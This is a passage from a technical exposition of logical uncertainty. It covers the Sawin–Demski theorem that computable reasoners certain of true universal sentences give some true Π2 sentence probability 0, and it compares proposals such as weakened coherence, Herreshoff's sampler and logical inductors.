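3. If one of these completions were standard, f(G) would be an ordinary number that is less than 1 but greater than 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and every later fraction in the sequence. There is no such number.

All the weight is therefore on theories in which P(G) falls short of 1 by less than any ordinary fraction. These "tiny bits" caused no problem in describing the 30% sentence, but a function whose values are ordinary numbers cannot fall short of 1 by such an amount.

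The second step requires countable additivity. Suppose that T consists of the sentences common to all standard theories, and assign measure P(φ) to the set of standard theories that contain φ. This measure is concentrated on standard theories, is finitely additive, and still satisfies a form of the reflection principle. It is not countably additive, because for each k the set of standard theories with f(G) below 1 − 1/k has measure 0, but the union of these sets contains every standard theory in which f(G) is below 1.

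The theorem also brings back the conflict with the Gaifman condition. Suppose T includes the fact that any probability below 1 is below 1 − 1/k for some number k. Then "there is a k such that P(G) < 1 − 1/k" has probability 1, but "P(G) < 1 − 1/k" has probability 0 for each particular k. So no reflective distribution over such a theory satisfies the Gaifman condition, and any such k must be nonstandard.

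Tarski's theorem already implied that a definable coherent prior assigns probability 0 to true arithmetic. Fallenstein's proof does not assume that the distribution is definable, so it also covers reflective distributions to which the argument from Tarski's theorem does not apply.

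## The Sawin–Demski theorem

Sawin proved at the July 2013 workshop that if a computable reasoner comes to believe every true universal sentence, its probability for some true Π2 sentence tends to 0. This does not follow from giving true arithmetic as a whole probability 0, because a reasoner can do that and still assign an appropriate probability to every true sentence.

Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski, then at the University of Southern California, wrote a technical report on the result, which MIRI released in December 2014. According to the abstract, Π1 convergence and "some plausible coherence properties" together imply "arbitrarily low limiting probabilities assigned to some short true Π2 statements". The proof below is a reconstruction that derives a limiting probability of exactly 0 from four premises. Sawin and Demski's hypotheses and argument may differ in detail.

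### Four premises

Let P_n(φ) be the reasoner's probability for φ at stage n, and P(φ) its limit. The premises are:

- Approximability: a program computes P_n(φ) for every sentence φ and every n, and these guesses converge to P(φ).
- Π1 convergence: if a universal sentence is true, its limiting probability is 1.
- The existential rule: "there is an x such that φ(x)" is at least as probable as each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on.
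- The negation rule: the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.

We negate a sentence with its quantifiers at the front by swapping "for every" and "there is" throughout and negating the relation at the end. So the negation of a Π2 sentence is a Σ2 sentence.

Both rules apply only to the limits. *Inductive Coherence* (2016), which studies algorithms whose successive probabilities converge to a coherent distribution, points out that the approximations cannot be required to be completely coherent. A reasoner may therefore break both rules at every finite stage, as long as the violations converge to zero.

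The two rules are much weaker than coherence. They allow a reasoner to give different probabilities to two sentences that PA proves equivalent, or even probability 0 to a Π2 sentence that PA proves.

### Why some true Π2 sentence gets probability 0

Every true Σ2 sentence has probability 1, as under full coherence, because it has a true universal instance with probability 1 and the existential rule gives the sentence the same probability. Every false Π2 sentence has probability 0 by the negation rule, because its negation is a true Σ2 sentence.

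Suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a positive probability. A Π2 sentence φ would then be true exactly when P(φ) > 0, which holds exactly when

there are k and N such that, for every n ≥ N, P_n(φ) > 1/k.

By approximability, a program can check whether P_n(φ) > 1/k, so this condition has Σ2 form. The true Π2 sentences would then form a Σ2 set, which is impossible. At least one true Π2 sentence therefore has limiting probability 0.

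### A sentence about its own probability

This argument does not identify the sentence, but Gödel's method of self-reference produces one. Let γ be the sentence

for every k and every N there is an n ≥ N such that P_n(γ) < 1/k.

The sentence γ states that, for every positive fraction, the reasoner's guesses for γ fall below that fraction at arbitrarily late stages. If the guesses converge, this means that γ's limiting probability is 0.

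To see what happens to γ, suppose that the guesses for it never fall below 1/3 from stage 1,000 on.

1. "For every n from 1,000 on, P_n(γ) is at least 1/3" is then a true universal sentence, since approximability lets a program check each case.
2. Π1 convergence gives this universal sentence probability 1.
3. It is an instance of the negation of γ, which states that such a k and N exist. By the existential rule, the negation also has probability 1.
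4. The negation rule leaves probability 0 for γ. The guesses must therefore sink towards 0, contrary to the supposition.

The same reasoning rules out every other positive lower bound and every other starting stage. The guesses for γ therefore come arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. This is what γ states, so γ is true. Approximability also requires the guesses to converge, so their limit must be 0. Without convergence, the guesses could keep rising away from 0, but they would still keep returning arbitrarily close to it.

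A technical point arises because the two rules allow equivalent sentences to have different probabilities. γ must itself have Π2 form, and being equivalent to a Π2 sentence is not enough. One way to build it is as follows:

1. Let F(z) be the formula "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y, z)". The relation R reads z as a pair consisting of a formula and a program. It replaces the variable in that formula with the number z, which yields a sentence s.
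2. R reads x as a pair (k, N) and y as a pair (n, t). It holds if n ≥ N and the program outputs an nth guess for s below 1/k within t steps. The limit on steps ensures that checking R always ends.
3. Let c be the number that encodes F together with the reasoner's program. Then γ is the sentence F(c).

When R makes the substitution for c, the resulting sentence s is F(c), or γ itself.

The construction also explains the word "short" in the abstract. The formula F is the same for every reasoner, and only the number c varies. Since c contains the program only once, its length in a notation like binary is roughly proportional to the program's length. A reasoner with a short program therefore fails on a sentence short enough to write down.

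The result holds even if the reasoner isn't completely certain of true universal sentences. Suppose it gives each one a limiting probability of at least 99%. Then, by the two rules, every false Π2 sentence has a limiting probability of at most 1%. Replacing "below 1/k" in γ with "below 1% + 1/k" produces a true Π2 sentence whose limiting probability is also at most 1%.

Raising the probability of γ to 1 by hand doesn't solve the problem either. It produces a new program, and if that program still meets the premises, it makes the same kind of mistake on another sentence. Putnam's diagonal argument works in the same way.

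### Full coherence makes the premises contradictory

Every coherent distribution obeys a broader version of the existential rule: if PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). If this version replaces the existential rule, no assignment of probabilities meets all four premises.

The proof turns probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts. The verdict on a sentence starts as "yes", changes to "no" when a guess at its probability falls below 0.4, and changes back to "yes" when a guess rises above 0.6. Guesses that converge can't cross the gap between 0.4 and 0.6 infinitely often, so every verdict eventually settles. If it settles on "yes", the limiting probability is at least 0.4, and if it settles on "no", the limiting probability is at most 0.6.

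Now let ν be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "from some stage on, the verdict on ν is always no".

- Suppose the verdict settles on "no" from stage 1,000 on. The sentence "from stage 1,000 on, the verdict on ν is always no" is universal and true, so it has probability 1. It implies ν, so ν has probability 1 as well. But the verdict "no" requires a probability of at most 0.6.
- Suppose the verdict settles on "yes" from stage 1,000 on. The sentence "from stage 1,000 on, the verdict on ν is always yes" then has probability 1. PA proves that it implies the negation of ν, so the negation has probability 1 and ν has probability 0. But the verdict "yes" requires a probability of at least 0.4.

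The verdict must settle one way or the other, so no such assignment exists.

In the earlier example of a sentence about its own probability staying below 30%, a coherent reasoner with Π1 convergence could avoid contradiction by converging to exactly 30%. The gap between 0.4 and 0.6 rules out this kind of escape, because the verdict settles wherever the limit lies. No approximable reasoner is both fully coherent and right about all true universal sentences, so the example only describes what such a reasoner would have had to do. The argument that the reasoner believes true bounds on its own probabilities still holds for a weakly coherent reasoner, because it needs only Π1 convergence and the existential rule.

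Weak coherence also suffices for half of the proof about ν. The existential rule gives ν probability 1 if the verdict settles on "no". But the negation of ν is a Π2 sentence, "the verdict is yes infinitely often", and the existential rule never forces a sentence of this kind to be probable. To complete the contradiction, the reasoner would have to infer "infinitely often" from "always, from stage 1,000 on". This inference is simple, and it seems strange to call a reasoner coherent in any ordinary sense if it fails to make it.

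The same conclusion follows from Jeroslow's theorem, which implies that no approximable completion of PA contains every true universal sentence. The search that turns a coherent distribution into a completion of PA keeps only sentences with positive probability. If the distribution is approximable, so is the completion. If the distribution also gives every true universal sentence probability 1, the search never accepts the negation of one, so the completion contains them all, which contradicts Jeroslow's theorem.

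### How far a coherent reasoner falls short

The contradiction arises even with probabilities well below 1. Suppose that a coherent, approximable distribution gave every true universal sentence at least 0.51, and that the gap for verdicts were narrowed to the range from 0.495 to 0.505. A "no" on ν would require P(ν) to be at most 0.505, but ν would have at least 0.51. A "yes" would require P(ν) to be at least 0.495, but the negation of ν would have at least 0.51, leaving at most 0.49 for ν. Every coherent, approximable distribution therefore gives some true universal sentence a probability below 0.51.

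Conditioning lowers this bound all the way to 0.

1. List the true universal sentences in any order. Let A_n be the conjunction of the first n of them, and let m be the limit of P(A_n). Suppose that m is positive.
2. Choose n so that P(A_n) is below 1.9m, and condition the distribution on A_n. The result is still coherent and approximable.
3. For any true universal sentence U, some longer conjunction on the list implies both U and A_n. So P(U and A_n) is at least m, and the probability of U given A_n is more than m/1.9m, or about 0.526.
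4. The conditioned distribution therefore gives every true universal sentence more than 0.51, which is impossible. So m is 0.

Each conjunction A_n is equivalent to a single universal sentence, because one can check all n properties of each number together. Therefore, for any ε > 0, every coherent, approximable distribution gives some true universal sentence a probability below ε.

This limitation applies to Demski's 2012 prior when its sampling starts from the axioms of PA. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant of that prior, developed with Fallenstein and Demski, which samples Turing machines instead of sentences. The variant has the same limitation if it starts from PA, and so do the limiting probabilities of a logical inductor that reasons from PA.

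The result also shows that Mercier and colleagues, who gave up the Gaifman condition to obtain coherent, approximable distributions, could not have kept even its lowest level. The conflict with Tarski's theorem alone does not show this, because it requires the condition at every level of the hierarchy.

### A reasoner that meets the premises

Since full coherence makes the premises contradictory, one should check that weak coherence does not. The following rule meets all four. At stage n, the reasoner searches the first n proofs in PA for a proof or refutation of the given sentence, which has its quantifiers at the front. If the search finds a proof, the answer is 1, and if it finds a refutation, the answer is 0. Otherwise, the answer depends on the form of the sentence:

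| Form of the sentence | Answer while PA has not settled it |
|---|---|
| Π1 | 1 |
| Σ1 | 0 |
| Two or more alternating quantifier blocks, starting with "there is" | 1 |
| Two or more alternating quantifier blocks, starting with "for every" | 0 |

Each answer changes at most once, so the rule is approximable. PA never refutes a true universal sentence, so every such sentence ends at 1. Whenever PA proves an instance of an existential sentence, it also proves the existential sentence, and the table's defaults also satisfy the existential rule. One of a sentence and its negation always ends at 1 and the other at 0. Every theorem of PA also ends at 1.

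It fails to respect some implications that PA proves. "Some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1" is a Σ1 sentence that PA does not settle, so it gets 0. Adding a redundant quantifier gives "there is an x such that, for every y, x encodes a proof of 0 = 1 and y = y". PA proves the two sentences equivalent, but the second has Σ2 form and gets 1.

The rule also gives probability 0 to every true Π2 sentence that PA does not prove. If the twin prime conjecture is true but not provable in PA, this reasoner rejects it permanently. The theorem guarantees only some failures of this kind, and a cleverer reasoner can have fewer. Still, the example shows that the theorem has content when coherence is weak.

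Three examples show what one can achieve by relaxing each requirement in turn:

| Approximable? | Coherence | Π1 convergence? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Full | No | Demski's 2012 prior, started from PA |
| Yes | Existential and negation rules | Yes | The search rule above |
| No | Full | Yes | A completion built from PA and all true universal sentences |

The result depends on approximability. Averaging infinitely many completions of the kind in the last row, each with a different sentence moved to the front, gives a fully coherent distribution with Π1 convergence in which no true sentence has probability 0. This distribution is arithmetically definable, but its definition is one level higher than those of the approximable distributions.

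An analogous theorem holds at that higher level. If a distribution has a definition of this complexity, obeys the two rules, and gives probability 1 to every true Π2 sentence, then it gives probability 0 to some true Π3 sentence. The proof is the same, with one more quantifier throughout. The pattern continues up the hierarchy, so a more powerful reasoner still fails, but on more complex sentences.

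### Two statements of the result

In 2013, Demski stated the theorem for any "logically coherent, approximable" distribution that gives true universal sentences probability 1. If "coherent" has its full sense, the statement is vacuously true, because no such distribution exists. It would be equally true that all such distributions give every true Π2 sentence probability 1. Demski was discussing at the time whether Π1 convergence was worth its drawbacks, which suggests that he thought it was compatible with full coherence.

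Garrabrant and colleagues separate the two results in 2016. They list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty and note which combinations are impossible. One impossible combination is computable approximability, coherence in the limit, and "Gaifman inductivity", their name for becoming certain of a true universal sentence as one sees all its examples. They do not attribute this stronger result, about full coherence, to anyone. They credit Sawin and Demski with showing that no reasoner can combine computable approximability, Gaifman inductivity, and non-dogmatism, a result that requires only "a very weak form" of coherence.

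This second combination matches the four premises well, except for "non-dogmatism", which Garrabrant and colleagues use to mean that a reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs without a proof or disproof. Taken literally, this conflicts with Gaifman inductivity even without coherence or approximability, because Con(PA) is true but PA does not prove it. The theorem adds something only if non-dogmatism means just that no true sentence gets limiting probability 0.

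The same distinction matters for logical inductors. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that their algorithm cannot have Gaifman inductivity because it is approximable, approximately coherent and non-dogmatic. Non-dogmatism is enough to rule it out, but the stronger result shows that weakening non-dogmatism would not have allowed Gaifman inductivity as long as the limit stayed coherent.

Garrabrant and colleagues also cite Sawin and Demski for the claim that the prior of Hutter and his co-authors has no computable approximation. This follows from the theorem because that prior, once conditioned on the axioms of PA, meets the other three premises and assigns every true sentence a positive probability.

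### Whether Gaifman and Snir had already proved it

In an online discussion, Alex Mennen and another participant thought that Sawin's result was probably not a special case of a theorem that Gaifman and Snir published in 1982. The two results sound very similar, since Gaifman and Snir's Theorem 3.7 states that some consistent Π2 sentence has probability 0 under every definable prior. Mennen had looked at the paper. The other participant had read part of it and would not have been surprised to find some other relevant theorem there. Someone pointed out in a further reply that Gaifman and Snir consider only priors that are certain of every arithmetical truth and therefore undefinable on the whole language, whereas Sawin's result concerns computable reasoners.

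The proofs support this answer. Gaifman and Snir's sentence is the hypothesis that the coin tosses match arithmetical truth. It is consistent because the tosses could fall that way, but its truth depends on how they fall. A sentence without empirical predicates cannot replace it, because Gaifman and Snir's priors give every true arithmetical sentence probability 1. γ, by contrast, is a true sentence of pure arithmetic.

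The order of choice also differs, since Gaifman and Snir have one sentence that defeats every definable prior, while γ depends on the reasoner's program. No single true arithmetical sentence could defeat all the reasoners that meet the four premises. One can add a true Π2 sentence to PA as an axiom and let the search rule look for proofs in the enlarged system. The rule then answers 1 to that sentence and still meets the premises because all the axioms are true.

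Even the appearance of Π2 in both results is partly a coincidence. Gaifman and Snir's sentence lists the rules that truth obeys. Only one needs two quantifiers, the rule that a universal sentence is true exactly when all its instances are. They show that adding an empirical function symbol F to the language removes the need for the second quantifier. Let F(v) be 0 if v encodes a true sentence, and let F(v) − 1 be a counterexample if v encodes a false universal sentence. F supplies the counterexample whose existence the second quantifier asserted, so the whole sentence becomes universal. In their setting, a universal sentence can therefore have probability 0 under every definable prior, so their theorem has no special connection with the step from Π1 to Π2. In Sawin and Demski's theorem, the failure appears at Π2 because the reasoner gets Π1 sentences right.

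Another remark in Gaifman and Snir's paper comes closer. In their framework, an arithmetical sentence is true exactly when its probability is above 1/2. If a program could approximate the probabilities of all Σ2 sentences, it could also approximate their truth values, which is impossible. Sawin and Demski's proof likewise turns a probability threshold into a definition of truth at a particular level. However, Gaifman and Snir's remark assumes that the prior is right about every arithmetical sentence. The Sawin–Demski theorem allows the reasoner to be wrong about true Π2 sentences, and shows that it must be as wrong as possible about some of them. The earlier paper contains the technique, but the theorem itself seems to be due to the 2013 workshop.

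### Soft and hard failure

Demski regarded the theorem as a serious objection to Π1 convergence. He thought the purpose of using probabilities for mathematics was to allow "soft failure", where a reasoner without full knowledge still assigns reasonable probabilities. Π1 convergence leads to "hard failures" instead.

γ is a particularly awkward case. Anyone who accepts that the reasoner meets the four premises can prove γ in a few lines, and yet the reasoner's own probability for it goes to 0. If the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to exactly 1, the reasoner becomes certain that its guesses for γ will stay above some positive fraction, even as they sink towards 0. PA does not help it if, like the search rule, it comes to believe every theorem of PA. In that case PA cannot prove γ, so it cannot prove that the reasoner meets the premises either.

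Demski thought some of these failures were worse than others. Some correspond to errors that probabilistic reflection makes unavoidable, and he found those "quite tolerable". For example, a reflective distribution must assign probability 0 to a sentence equivalent to "my probability is 0", even though this makes the sentence true. If the sentence had a positive probability, the distribution would assign probability 1 to that fact, and hence probability 0 to the sentence, which is a contradiction. But Demski warned that there could be many more errors than these.

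The true Π2 sentences with positive probability form a Σ2 set. If those with probability 0 also formed a Σ2 set, then the set of all true Π2 sentences would be Σ2, which is impossible. Infinitely many true Π2 sentences therefore have probability 0, and no approximable procedure can identify all of them.

They also occur among ordinary-looking sentences, such as "this program halts on infinitely many inputs." Let program e contain a copy of the reasoner's program. Given a positive number x, e searches for a stage n ≥ x at which the reasoner's probability for "program e halts on infinitely many inputs" is below 1/x, and halts if it finds one. (A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's allows a program to refer to its own code in this way.) If e halted on only finitely many inputs, the reasoner's probability for the sentence would go to 0, so every search would succeed and e would halt on every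 positive input, a contradiction. So e halts on infinitely many inputs. This is possible only if the probability goes to 0, so e halts on every positive input, and the reasoner's probability for a true sentence goes to 0.

However, among sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)", with no other quantifiers, a reasoner can confine its hard failures to a smaller set than the search rule does. Let S be any Σ2 set of true sentences of this form. Then φ is in S exactly when there is an x such that Q(φ, x, y) holds for every y, where Q is checkable. At stage n, the reasoner finds the smallest x that no y up to n has ruled out, and gives φ probability 2⁻ˣ. If φ is in S, this probability settles on a positive value. Otherwise every x is eventually ruled out, and the probability goes to 0. The negation of φ gets 1 minus the probability of φ.

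The reasoner uses the search rule for sentences with no quantifiers or with quantifiers of only one kind. Every other sentence gets probability 1 if it starts with "there is" and 0 if it starts with "for every", even if PA proves or disproves it. This assignment satisfies the four premises. The existential rule holds for the negation of φ because, if one of the negation's universal instances is true, φ is false and so lies outside the chosen set, which gives φ probability 0 and its negation probability 1.

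For instance, the sentences of φ's form that follow from PA together with all true universal sentences form a Σ2 set, and all of them are true. A reasoner can therefore give every one of them a positive probability. If the twin prime conjecture follows from PA and some true universal sentence, this reasoner will not rule it out, even if no one ever finds the universal sentence or a proof of it. One can add more true axioms in the same way if a program can recognise them. However, the positive probabilities may be very small, and the reasoner gets them only by ignoring many implications that PA proves.

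## Giving up a premise: weaker coherence or permanent doubt

Anyone who wants probabilities that a program can approximate has two main ways to respond to the Sawin–Demski theorem. One is to keep Π1 convergence and weaken coherence, so that a reasoner may withhold belief from both a sentence and its negation. The other is to keep coherence and accept that the reasoner will never be certain of some universal truths.

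### Bets that nobody settles

The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. If φ and ψ are incompatible, a $1 bet on "φ or ψ" pays exactly when one of the separate $1 bets on φ and ψ pays. If the price of the combined bet differs from the sum of the separate prices, a bookmaker can buy whichever side is cheaper, sell the other and keep the difference.

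Demski pointed out in 2013 that this argument assumes every bet is eventually settled, whereas mathematicians who bet on a conjecture may never see a proof or a refutation. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* works out how much of the argument holds without this assumption. Suppose an agent prices φ at 30 cents, "not φ" at 20 cents and "φ or not φ" at $1. A bookmaker who sells the agent "φ or not φ" and buys the other two bets gains 50 cents up front. But "φ or not φ" is provable at once, so the bookmaker owes the agent $1 immediately and may never collect on φ or its negation.

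The argument still works in the other direction. If the separate bets cost more than the combined one, the bookmaker sells the separate bets and buys the combined one, which pays whenever either of the others does. For incompatible φ and ψ, the argument therefore supports only

P(φ) + P(ψ) ≤ P(φ or ψ).

A coherent distribution satisfies this inequality, so the weaker argument does not count against coherence. It just gives no reason to insist on it.

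Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (2001) keeps additivity and changes the logic instead. His example is a bet on whether the defendant in a famous murder case was guilty. Winners receive $1 plus interest from the day of the bet, so a delay costs them nothing. A bettor can still sensibly offer less than 50 cents for each side, because the truth may never come out.

In intuitionistic logic, proving "A or B" without assumptions requires proving A or proving B, so "φ or not φ" is not a logical truth. Weatherson requires the following, where "logical" and "implies" refer to this logic:

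- logical truths have probability 1 and logical falsehoods 0;
- if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B);
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

It follows that P(φ) + P(not φ) = P(φ or not φ), which may be less than 1. Weatherson argues that people who bet under these conditions avoid Dutch books exactly when their degrees of belief meet the three requirements. He assumes that the bettors are logically omniscient within intuitionistic logic.

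| Rule | P(φ) | P(not φ) | P(φ or not φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical coherence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| The inequality alone | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Intuitionistic probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Neither of the weaker rules avoids the theorem. Its negation rule already allows a gap. The existential rule still holds when some bets are never settled, because a proof of φ(17) yields a proof of "there is an x such that φ(x)". The betting argument also supports P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ implies ψ. By the earlier argument about yes-or-no verdicts, no approximable reasoner with Π1 convergence can satisfy all these inequalities and also obey the negation rule. Intuitionistic arithmetic proves every implication that argument uses, so the result covers Weatherson's probabilities too.

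Unsettled bets also weaken the case for Π1 convergence. If only a proof in PA can settle a bet, a bet on Con(PA) never pays, and it is hard to see why anyone should offer nearly $1 for it.

### Sampling only universal sentences

Marcello Herreshoff, one of the researchers behind the probabilistic reflection principle, proposed an extreme version of this approach at the July 2013 workshop. Demski's 2012 prior samples sentences of every form, whereas Herreshoff suggested sampling only universal ones. Starting from PA, the sampler behaves as follows:

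1. If it draws a false universal sentence, it rejects it, because PA refutes every such sentence.
2. If it draws a true one, it accepts it, because true sentences cannot contradict one another or PA.
3. It eventually draws every universal sentence. With probability 1, then, it ends with the same theory T, which consists of PA and all the true universal sentences.

The probability of φ is the chance that the sampled theory proves φ, so it is 1 if T proves φ and 0 otherwise. T proves exactly the true Σ2 sentences among all Σ2 sentences, because each true one has a true universal instance and T proves no false sentence. No program can approximate these probabilities, because guesses that always converged to the right answer would make the set of true Π2 sentences Σ2, which it is not.

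Herreshoff's proposal changes the meaning of probability 0 from disbelief to lack of support. For example, the Π2 sentence "every program that PA proves to halt does halt" is true, but T proves neither it nor its negation. Herreshoff's reasoner therefore gives both probability 0 and would not buy a bet on either at any positive price. The search rule from the previous section also gives the sentence probability 0, but it gives the negation probability 1, so it disbelieves a true sentence.

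Demski thought this proposal probably did not meet the requirements of intuitionistic probability, though he had not worked it out. He was right, because T is a classical theory and proves "φ or not φ" even when it proves neither side. The left side of Weatherson's third requirement is then 0 and the right side is 1. Replacing PA with its intuitionistic counterpart fixes this, because that system, together with the true universal sentences, proves a disjunction only if it proves one of the two sides. The Σ2 sentences it proves are still exactly the true ones, so the beliefs remain impossible to approximate.

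The proposal also gives up most of the benefit of using probabilities. Every run of the sampler ends in the same theory, so the only probabilities are 0 and 1, which rules out the "soft failure" that Demski wanted. Herreshoff's reasoner avoids false certainty about the twin prime conjecture, but if T doesn't settle the conjecture, the reasoner leaves it without a probability.

An approximable reasoner with Π1 convergence cannot even avoid becoming certain of a false sentence. Let δ be the Σ2 sentence "the reasoner's guesses for the probability of δ eventually stay below some fraction smaller than 1". If the limiting probability of δ were less than 1, δ would be true, and Π1 convergence and the existential rule would give it probability 1. So its limiting probability must be 1, which makes δ false. This argument doesn't use the negation rule, so it holds however large a gap the reasoner allows.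 If the reasoner does obey the negation rule, it gives probability 0 to the negation of δ, which is a true Π2 sentence, and here the 0 does mean disbelief.

### Learning one inference at a time

Mercier and colleagues end their 2026 paper with another proposal for weakening coherence. Instead of being certain of every theorem of PA, a reasoner would only have to satisfy

P(B given A and "A implies B") = 1.

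Someone who has learned A and that A implies B must accept B. Mercier and colleagues suggest defining probabilities that meet this requirement over "impossible worlds", which are sets of sentences that need not be consistent. They leave the details to further research.

A computable distribution can meet this demand. List all finite sets of sentences. Enlarge each set by adding B whenever it contains both A and "A implies B", and repeat until nothing new appears. The process ends because each added sentence is the second half of an implication already in the set. Give the ith enlarged set weight 2⁻ⁱ, and let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the sets that contain it. A program can calculate this probability to within 2⁻ⁿ by checking the first n sets. Learning A and "A implies B" eliminates every set that doesn't contain both, and all the remaining sets contain B.

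The requirement is so weak that the reasoner in the example begins with no special confidence in 1 + 1 = 2, and some of its worlds contain both a sentence and its negation. The reasoner also has to learn separately that "for every x, φ(x)" implies φ(0).

The demand also fails to avoid the impossibility result if the reasoner eventually learns all the axioms of PA and of logic. Garrabrant and colleagues set up PA so that its only rule of inference is the step from A and "A implies B" to B. If PA proves that φ implies ψ, the proof uses finitely many axioms. Once the reasoner has learned them, it is certain of the implication, and every remaining world that contains φ also contains ψ. So P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) from then on. If the probabilities also converge and obey the negation rule in the limit, the reasoner cannot have Π1 convergence.

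*Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* considers a related requirement, that the probabilities at each stage be coherent with respect to the contradictions a theorem prover has found so far. Since the prover eventually finds every contradiction, the limiting probabilities are fully coherent, and the same result applies. Both proposals describe sensible behaviour for a reasoner that is still thinking, but neither changes which limits are possible.

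### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction takes the other option and keeps coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and on day n anyone can buy or sell shares in φ at the price P_n(φ). A slow process publishes theorems of PA, for instance by listing on day n all those with proofs of at most n characters.

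A trader is a strategy for buying and selling whose orders depend continuously on the prices. It is efficient if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings on day n under every assignment of truth values that is compatible, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed level but have no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

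If "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Shares bought before the theorem was proved might look worthless until then, but each share bought afterward would bring a sure profit of 50 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues value unsettled bets differently than the weakened Dutch book argument does. In their example, PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining truth assignment, and they count the difference as profit. The same prices would be acceptable if the shares could pay only on a proof of φ or a proof of ψ.

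Two properties of the limits follow:

- Convergence: the prices of every sentence approach a limit. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high.
- Limit coherence: the limiting prices form a coherent distribution. Otherwise a trader could profit again and again from the mismatch.

Limit coherence already rules out Π1 convergence, since a logical inductor is computable. A third property, non-dogmatism, keeps the limiting probability of a sentence φ below 1 if PA does not prove φ, and above 0 if PA does not refute it. Convergence therefore fails for every true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove.

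To see why, suppose the price of "PA is inconsistent" tended to 0. A trader with $1 could buy a share for at most 50 cents when the price fell below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. No theorem of PA rules out the assignments under which these shares are worth $1 each, so the trader would exploit the market. The price must therefore stay above some positive level, and the probability of Con(PA) stays below 1.

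This trader never collects any money, because PA is consistent. It profits only under assignments that describe nonstandard models. If holdings were valued by the ordinary numbers alone, a trader who bought a share in the same true sentence every day would exploit the market unless the sentence's price tended to $1. The limiting prices would then have to match arithmetical truth, which no program can achieve.

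### Doubt about the consistency of PA

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a lower bound on the limiting probability of a sentence that PA does not refute. Let κ(φ) be the prefix complexity of φ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ. For each logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that

- if PA does not refute φ, its limiting probability is at least C · 2^(−κ(φ));
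- if PA does not prove φ, its limiting probability is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

The bounds therefore allow complicated sentences to get closer to 0 or 1 than simple ones. Because C may be very small, they allow the limit for Con(PA) to be near 0.999 or near 0.001. Garrabrant and colleagues state that the limit need not be particularly high.

The bounded versions of the claim behave differently. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1 as n increases. Each such claim is a theorem, because a proof in PA can check the finitely many possible proofs one by one. The claim is also quick to write down, even when that check would outlast the universe. If the prices kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the theorem to be proved, and make at least a cent.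 The same argument works for any other price below $1, so the inductor has to price these claims near $1 long before anyone can verify them.

If c is the limiting probability of Con(PA), the prices are as follows:

| Claim on day n | Price as n grows |
|---|---|
| PA has no contradiction of f(n) or fewer symbols | tends to 1 |
| PA has no contradiction of any length | tends to c, where 0 < c < 1 |
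| PA has a contradiction, but only beyond f(n) symbols | tends to 1 − c |

The inductor resembles the reasoner who reserved probability 0.1 for a non-black raven beyond all the numbered ones. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the inductor, when asked whether PA is consistent in general, "will start waxing philosophical about non-standard numbers".

The same pattern holds for every true universal sentence that PA does not prove. A program that searches for a counterexample never halts, but the inductor always assigns some probability to its halting. However, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the program halting within f(n) steps tends to 0.

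Accepting bounded consistency is easy on its own. The search rule does it too, but it also treats an inconsistent system as consistent until it finds a contradiction. A logical inductor does better, because for any sequence of inconsistent systems that a program can write down quickly, its price on day n for "the nth system is consistent" tends to 0, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then.

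The doubt about Con(PA) does interfere with self-knowledge. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) describes an inductor with an extra instruction to set all prices to 0 forever if the published theorems ever turn out to be inconsistent. This never happens, but the instruction lets PA prove that the prices converge. PA also proves that the limiting price of a tautology is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. If c is 0.9, the inductor's price for the tautology tends to 1, but its expectation of that price's limit tends to 0.9. A reasoner with Π1 convergence and the existential rule would instead become certain of every true bound on its limiting probabilities.

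Garrabrant asked whether some inductor over PA avoids this mismatch. A reader's reply sketches a proof that learning PA is consistent would not noticeably change what the inductor expects its price to be on day f(n), for any computable f that satisfies some mild conditions. If the proof works, the doubt distorts only the inductor's expectations about the infinite limit.

### Which desiderata to keep

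Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen desiderata on their list, and the rest of the first twelve followed. They did not start by deciding to give up Gaifman inductivity (certainty about universal truths).

| Desideratum | Logical inductors |
|---|---|
| 1. Computable approximability | Met by design |
| 2–11, including coherence in the limit (2) and non-dogmatism (6) | Follow from the criterion |
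| 12. Approximate inexploitability | Met by design |
| 13. Gaifman inductivity | Impossible together with 1 and 2 |
| 14. Efficiency; 15. Decision rationality | Not met |
| 16. Answers to counterpossible questions; 17. Use of old evidence | Unclear |

Decision rationality means directing effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. A counterpossible question asks what would follow if some mathematical truth were false.

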